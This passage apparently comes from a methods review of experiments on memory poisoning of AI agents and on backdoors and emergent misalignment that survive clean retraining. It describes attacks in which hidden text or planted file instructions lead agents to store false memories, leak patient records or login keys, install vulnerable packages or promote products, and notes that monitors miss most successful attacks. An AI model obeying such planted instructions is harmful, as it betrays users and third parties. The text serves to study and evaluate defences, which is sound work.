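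The alternative is to keep the existing weights and continue training on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated the Llama backdoor. In another model, a backdoor that switched replies from English to German faded slowly, and its early decline did not reliably predict its later decline. The backdoor created by one mixture of poisoned and clean data at first faded faster than that created by another, but was stronger after 3,000 training steps. Examples that directly contradicted the behaviour worked much faster, though using them requires knowing what the model has learned. In GPT-3.5, 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30%.

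Further training may also teach a model to behave well only in the situations that people usually test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Harmful answers to the standard test questions fell almost to zero. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, which resemble the insecure-code examples, 0.41% of answers were harmful, compared with none from the original model. That is only about ten harmful answers out of 2,400 across three training runs, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much of the behaviour survives.

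A related experiment shows the same gap far more clearly, though it mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on them in turn. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 22.3% of questions under the Python prompt and to less than 0.4% without it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had concluded that light fine-tuning easily mitigates this type of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion may hold only for prompts that don't resemble the harmful training data.

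In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the tenth generation of models stopped naming owls altogether when the researchers removed the usual system prompt. Yet on every test prompt, the models' internal states were still shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. When the researchers added this shift to the original model's internal states, the original model named owls in 19% of answers without the system prompt. The trait was still in the weights, although the ordinary probe did not detect it.

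To test clean retraining, the evaluator should apply it to both the exposed and the neutral models, as with any washout. Some of the probes should then resemble the exposure data. The hotel assistant, for example, should be tested with the system prompt and format of the upvoted conversations as well as with an ordinary booking request.

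## What the other memory-poisoning experiments can show

In a memory-poisoning experiment, researchers get harmful or misleading content into an agent's memory and check whether the agent acts on it later. Most of them want to show that an attack is possible, so they design their tests differently from someone who wants to measure carryover. Six questions help to judge what their results show:

- Did the researchers run a matched branch without the exposure?
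- Did they probe the agent in a fresh session?
- Did they randomise the order of inputs or runs?
- Did they check that nothing survived from earlier runs?
- Did they measure storage, retrieval and behaviour separately?
- Did they report uncertainty?

The early attacks differed mainly in the access they required. AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, required the attacker to have direct write access to the agent's memory or knowledge base. A few malicious entries could then hijack the agent when it retrieved them, according to *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a paper on defending agents. With MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), which Shen Dong and colleagues presented in 2025, the attacker only had to query the agent as any user would. The agent itself saved the misleading entries, which could then affect its answers to other users.

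### What the agent already remembers

MINJA's developers reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that, on most datasets, over 70% of attacks produced the intended wrong answer. However, their agents had little else in memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attack still works when memory already holds legitimate entries.

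Their agent looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all staff. The attacker's queries link one patient's number to another's, so that a doctor who asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack but used one pair of patients and one later question, about the length of a stay in intensive care. With GPT-4o mini, the results were:

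| Memory before the attack | Most entries the agent could retrieve | Malicious entry retrieved | Wrong patient's data returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 100% | 62% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 27% | 7% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 50% | 20% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 100% | 38% |

Two of the six legitimate entries were about the same patient. The agent ranks entries by how closely their text matches the question, so these two often took the place of the malicious ones. But competition for places does not explain the whole drop. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the success rate when the malicious entry did reach the model. This was 62% with an empty memory and 25% to 40% with the legitimate entries, so correct examples also seem to weaken a malicious entry that the agent retrieves. (The last two rows used four attack queries instead of two, though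 a separate comparison found that this made little difference.)

The paper reports no confidence intervals, and some of its rates cannot come from 50 runs. The unrounded success rate in the second row is 6.67%. One success in 15 runs would give that rate, but no whole number of successes in 50 would. Even with only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.2% to 32%, all far below 62%, so the drop is convincing for this question and this pair of patients.

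With Llama 3.1, success fell from 53% to zero, but the runs differed in two ways. Some started with an empty memory, which the researchers cleared between attacks. The others started with six legitimate entries, and entries from earlier attacks accumulated. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of the legitimate entries from carryover between runs.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way, but this goes further than their data. Attacks still worked 59% to 69% of the time in the poisoning experiment described earlier that increased ordinary entries to 3,000. A few entries that closely match the later question may offer more protection than thousands that don't.

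They also tested a filter that gives each new entry a trust score. With GPT-4o mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so no malicious entry got into memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. A filter that rejects everything will always look safe, so a test needs to include harmless entries that the filter should accept.

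### From storage to action

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured storage, retrieval and behaviour separately for six models. To test storage, they gave an assistant documents containing hidden text meant to make it save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a brand of drink. They used 700 combinations of document and false fact. To test retrieval and behaviour, they placed false memories in the store themselves and started new conversations without the document. They therefore tested every model on the same number of later conversations, including models that had rarely stored anything.

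This makes the results for each stage easier to compare, but a high rate at one stage can make the whole attack look more successful than it is. In tasks that required the agent to take actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories. When the request was on a related subject, the memory system retrieved 94% of stored false memories, and Sonnet acted on 60% of those in its context. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 4% for the whole attack. The paper's own end-to-end rates for these tasks range from 3% to 66% across the models.

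False memories affected later sessions far more often when the request was related to them. The memory system retrieved 90% to 98% of false memories for related requests and 3% to 18% for unrelated ones. Once a memory was in context, it influenced 42% to 89% of sessions with related requests and at most 17% of those with unrelated requests.

The unrelated requests cannot replace an unexposed branch, because they change the probe. If an assistant does not mention a brand of drink while summarising a contract, that does not show how often it would recommend the brand when asked about drinks.

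Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on public websites, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They had picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attack can work on a live product but doesn't measure how often it does. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the model's low storage rate in the main experiment.

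Storage is also a poor guide to the danger of an attack in MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases by Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. They ran OpenClaw and Hermes on the same model. Their "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the agent stores the planted content. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored cases in which the agent acts on it in a follow-up session:

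| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Request that takes effect after the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated throughout the material | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible statement of fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
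| Invented record of a successful task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |

OpenClaw stored the requests in the second row almost four times as often as those in the first, but multiplying the storage rate by the behaviour rate gives nearly the same result for both rows, 9% and 8%. Across the five rows, this product averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes.

Dash and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Hermes automatically adding its saved memory to every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search its own. This is plausible, but MPBench does not measure retrieval, so it does not show whether OpenClaw failed to find the planted content or found it and ignored it.

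### When one attack changes the next

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) skipped the storage stage because, in early trials, they had difficulty getting agents to copy malicious instructions from outside material into the agents' own files. The researchers instead put the instructions in those files directly, as might happen if a user copied a configuration file from a public website. They tested Claude Code and Codex, each with two models, using attacks with three goals: to expose a private login key, to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, and to recommend a particular credit card.

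Each combination had ten runs. Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, so many of the differences between models are uncertain.

Some agents also went through three sessions, with a probe in the first and last and a harmless task in between. With the login-key attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction in 6 of 10 first probes and all 10 second probes. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that code left in the project by the first session made the same code seem normal later. That would be carryover through the project files, but the evidence is weak. Four runs followed the instruction only in the second probe and none only in the first, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125.

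With the package attack, Haiku's rate fell from 8 in 10 to 1 in 10, although the influence had not faded. The package was already installed, so the agent had nothing left to do at the second probe. Similarly, a patient cured by the first drug in a trial has nothing left for the second drug to treat.

The researchers also combined different attacks and ran every pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.7 installed the package in 7 of 10 runs after the credit-card attack, but in none of 10 after the login-key attack. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the login-key attack made the model more suspicious. But the login-key instruction was still in the workspace during the later session, so Opus may have become suspicious when it read the instruction again. The coding task also differed slightly between the two sequences.

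### A completed task with one wrong detail

Wang and colleagues designed MemHarmBench around the possibility that a successful attack may leave no visible sign in the later task. In one example, an expense record lists Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse, but a note from an earlier session contains an instruction to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The agent later writes a complete summary with the wrong recipient.

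The benchmark has 288 such cases, which could harm the user, the owner of a project or someone outside it. In the exposure session, the user asks the agent to adopt the workflow rules in its material, which include the attacker's rule. If the agent does not save the rule, it gets one follow-up request. These requests probably make the agent more likely to save the rule than if it had only read a document. The researchers then remove the material and give the agent an ordinary task in a new session.

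The experiments used OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. When the rule came from outside material and the agent had stored it, the attacker's detail appeared in 59% to 76% of results. On average, 56% of results contained the detail even though the agent otherwise completed the task and showed no looping, contradictions or other odd behaviour. A monitor that checked only for unfinished tasks and odd behaviour would therefore miss about four in five of the successful attacks.

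Results varied widely by type of attack. Attacks that changed a setting in a maintenance plan succeeded in 85% of stored cases and almost never disturbed the task. Attacks that tried to make the agent waste resources succeeded in only 35%, and 31% of those runs showed odd behaviour.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues saved the agent's memory after zero, two and four unrelated sessions and ran the probe on a separate copy each time. Claude Code with GPT-5 used the attacker's choice in 42, 39 and 36 of 120 cases. Between the first and last tests, the effect disappeared in nine cases and appeared in three, which is not clear evidence that it fades (p = 0.15).

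### The answers to the six questions

The table adds CarryoverBench and MemoryDojo, the two benchmarks that followed planted instructions across many sessions:

| Study | Branch without exposure | Fresh session for probe | Random order | Check for leftovers from earlier runs | Stages measured separately | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | No | Separate query; session not described | No | No; memory accumulated in some runs | Partly; one measure mixes storage and retrieval | No intervals |
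| *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues | None in the main results | Yes | Not described | Not described | All three | 95% intervals |
| MPBench, Dash and colleagues | No | Yes | Not described | Not described | Storage and behaviour | No intervals |
| *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and colleagues | No | Yes | No, but each pair of attacks in both orders | Not described | Behaviour, and whether the instruction stayed in the files | No intervals |
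| MemHarmBench, Wang and colleagues | In one experiment, with images | Yes | All run orders used equally in two experiments | Partly; later inputs checked for the attacker's value | Storage and behaviour | 95% intervals for the main results |
| CarryoverBench, Xu and colleagues | For task performance only | Yes | No; same request in every round | Partly; clean files restored in one experiment | Storage and behaviour | One run per task |
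| MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues | For task performance only | Yes | Not described | New memory for each run; no check described | All three | No intervals |

Almost all the studies use fresh sessions, and most measure storage separately from behaviour. Far fewer include an unexposed branch or check for leftovers. The study of hostile messages and summaries did include a matched neutral version, but it ran within single threads rather than across sessions.

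MemHarmBench's reported intervals are probably too narrow, because it ran each case three times and treated the repeats as independent. *Hidden in Memory* reports zero-width intervals for some rates of exactly zero, although a true rate of about 3% could produce no successes in 100 conversations.

### When an unexposed branch matters

Unexposed runs add little when the outcome is something like a payment to an attacker's bank account, because an agent would not produce the account number by chance. A few are still worth running, because if the number appears in one, something has leaked between the branches.

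A preference, by contrast, can appear without any attack, as with chain K's picks after the neutral guide. An assistant may recommend a popular credit card, rank a product first or skip an optional security step on its own. Some outcomes are in between. An agent might well install a software package that a project needs, but it has little reason to choose one particular outdated version.

MemHarmBench's image experiment shows how useful an unexposed branch can be. Claude Code saw a shop page in which the seller's image either was ordinary or contained text asking the agent to remember to rank the seller's product first. In a new session, the agent had to rank three products by their scores, and the seller's product had the lowest. Each of the 240 cases ran in both versions, whether or not the agent had stored the request:

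| | Seller's product ranked first after ordinary image | Not ranked first after ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first after image with request | 6 | 90 |
| Not ranked first after image with request | 0 | 144 |

The agent put the seller's product first in 40% of cases with the request and 2.5% without it, so carryover is 37.5 percentage points. Treating the cases as independent gives a 95% interval of about 31 to 44 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the cases come from only 12 families of similar pages.

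In six cases, the agent ranked the seller's product first although Wang and colleagues had found no trace of the request in its memory. They suggest that their search missed something or that the influence took another route. The results from the unexposed branch also allow a simpler explanation. The agent ranked the product first in six cases with the ordinary image, and it did so again in all six with the altered image. If these are the same six cases in which no trace was found, they may just be ordinary ranking mistakes.

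### Similar success rates, different measurements

Six of these studies report a rate between 60% and 67%, but the rates measure different things:

| Study | Rate | What the researchers counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | 62% | Answers with the wrong patient's data | Attacks on GPT-4o mini with an empty memory |
| Dash and colleagues | 67% | Planted content that Hermes stored | All test cases, averaged over six types |
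| Pulipaka and colleagues | 60% | Actions based on a false memory | Related tasks with the memory already in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context |
| Gadgil and colleagues | 63% | Actions the attacker wanted | Claude Haiku 4.5 runs with the instruction already in a file |
| Wang and colleagues | 62.5% | Results with the attacker's detail | Cases in which Claude Code with GPT-5 had stored the rule |
| Yang and colleagues | 60% | Runs with at least one later success | All mixed-task runs with Memora, up to 60 sessions long |

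The choice of denominator can make two agents in the same study look different. In MemHarmBench, OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash followed 76% of the rules it had stored, and Claude Code with GPT-5 followed 62.5%. But Claude Code had stored more rules, and attacks succeeded in 330 of 576 exposures for each agent.

The ranking of memory systems can also change with the model. In MemoryDojo, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna followed the planted instruction in 46% of later tasks with Letta's memory and 30% with Memora's. On GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 5% and 49%. MemoryDojo used the same tasks and planted text for each memory system. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable because the tasks and text differ too.

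The software around the model matters as well. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 stored nearly all the false memories with a memory setup modeled on ChatGPT's, but fewer with setups modeled on Claude's or Gemini's. Scoring rules also vary. In MemHarmBench, the agent must use the attacker's detail in its result, and quoting it does not count. In MPBench, a language model judges whether a reply reflects the planted instruction, which leaves more room for interpretation.

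### Worst-case tests and average effects

Attackers choose their wording, so an average over ordinary documents can badly understate the danger. In *Hidden in Memory*, a simple attack adapted from earlier work got GPT-5.5 to store a false memory in 4.2% of the behaviour cases. An automated search for better wording raised this to 99.8%. Someone who tested only the simple attack might have thought the model was safe.

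The same applies to defences. With Kimi K2.6, one set of protective instructions reduced the storage rate for false memories to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers let the search adapt to those instructions. For a serious harm, such as a leaked login key, a single successful attack that could not have happened by chance is enough to show that developers have something to fix.

A worst-case test cannot estimate how often ordinary use leads to harm, however, and a failed search does not prove that an agent is safe. The results also depend on how hard the researchers searched. The highest success rate found in a search tends to overstate the true rate, because luck helps determine which wording scores highest. Suppose 20 wordings each have a true success rate of 30% and the researchers test each one ten times. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to work about 58% of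 the time. Testing the winning wording on new cases removes this bias. Pulipaka and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used separate material for searching and testing.

A randomised comparison measures the size of an effect. A company can use one to estimate how many bookings shift to chain K, whether a new version of its assistant is less affected than the old one, or how much deleting an entry helps. However, the average effect won't reveal a rare wording that works every time unless the evaluator includes that wording in the test.

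The two approaches can be combined, using a search to find the strongest exposure on one set of snapshots and a forked experiment to measure its effect on another. Also testing an ordinary exposure, such as a typical marketing page, shows how much everyday risk differs from the worst case.

### *Bad Memory* as a forked experiment

The test of the credit-card attack would benefit most from a redesign. GPT-5.2 recommended the card in 4 of 10 runs, but the test had no unexposed branch, so the planted instruction could have raised the recommendation rate by anywhere from almost zero to 40 percentage points.

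Gadgil and colleagues used a single workspace, in which another file already required the assistant to stay neutral between brands. Opus 4.7 mentioned this conflict when it rejected the instruction, so its rate of zero may depend on that file. A new version could work like this:

1. Create 155 workspaces with different owners, finances and notes. Include the neutrality rule in a randomly chosen half.
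2. Save a snapshot of each workspace and fork it. In one branch, the user asks the agent to add a downloaded set of rules to its files, including a rule that promotes the card. In the other, a harmless rule about money, of the same length and format, takes its place. Flip a coin to decide which branch runs first.
3. End both sessions and record whether each rule is in the files.
4. Run the same ten ordinary sessions in both branches, in a new random order for each pair.
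5. Save both branches. On a fork of each, start a fresh session and ask how to manage everyday spending. Record whether the agent opens the file and whether it recommends the card, using a scorer that does not know which branch it is judging.
6. On further forks, delete the added rule in both branches and ask again.
7. Repeat the neutral branch for a random quarter of the workspaces to measure the noise floor.

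Before each run, the evaluator should compare the workspace with its snapshot to check for leftovers.

The downloaded rules give the experiment a real exposure session and match the situation Gadgil and colleagues had in mind. If 20% of pairs disagree, 155 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Detecting a 10-point change in that effect from the neutrality rule would take about four times as many pairs, because it compares one half of the workspaces with the other.

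*PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, switches the agent's memory on and off while holding the model, prompt, tools and limits fixed. This measures the total effect of memory well, but turning memory off here would also remove the neutrality rule and everything else the agent knows about the user.

The basic comparison takes 620 exposure and probe sessions for each model, plus the sessions in between. This need not be expensive, since MemHarmBench's experiments involved roughly 12,000 agent sessions and cost about $600, including automated scoring. Stronger models and longer tasks could cost several times as much per session.

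A second forked experiment could show why Opus stopped installing the package after the login-key attack. Both branches would begin with the same coding task, with the login-key instruction in one workspace and a harmless instruction in the other. The evaluator would then delete both instructions, add the package instruction to each workspace and set another coding task. If Opus still installed the package less often in the branch that had contained the login-key instruction, something would have carried over from the earlier session. If the difference disappeared, the original result probably occurred because the login-key instruction was still in the workspace.
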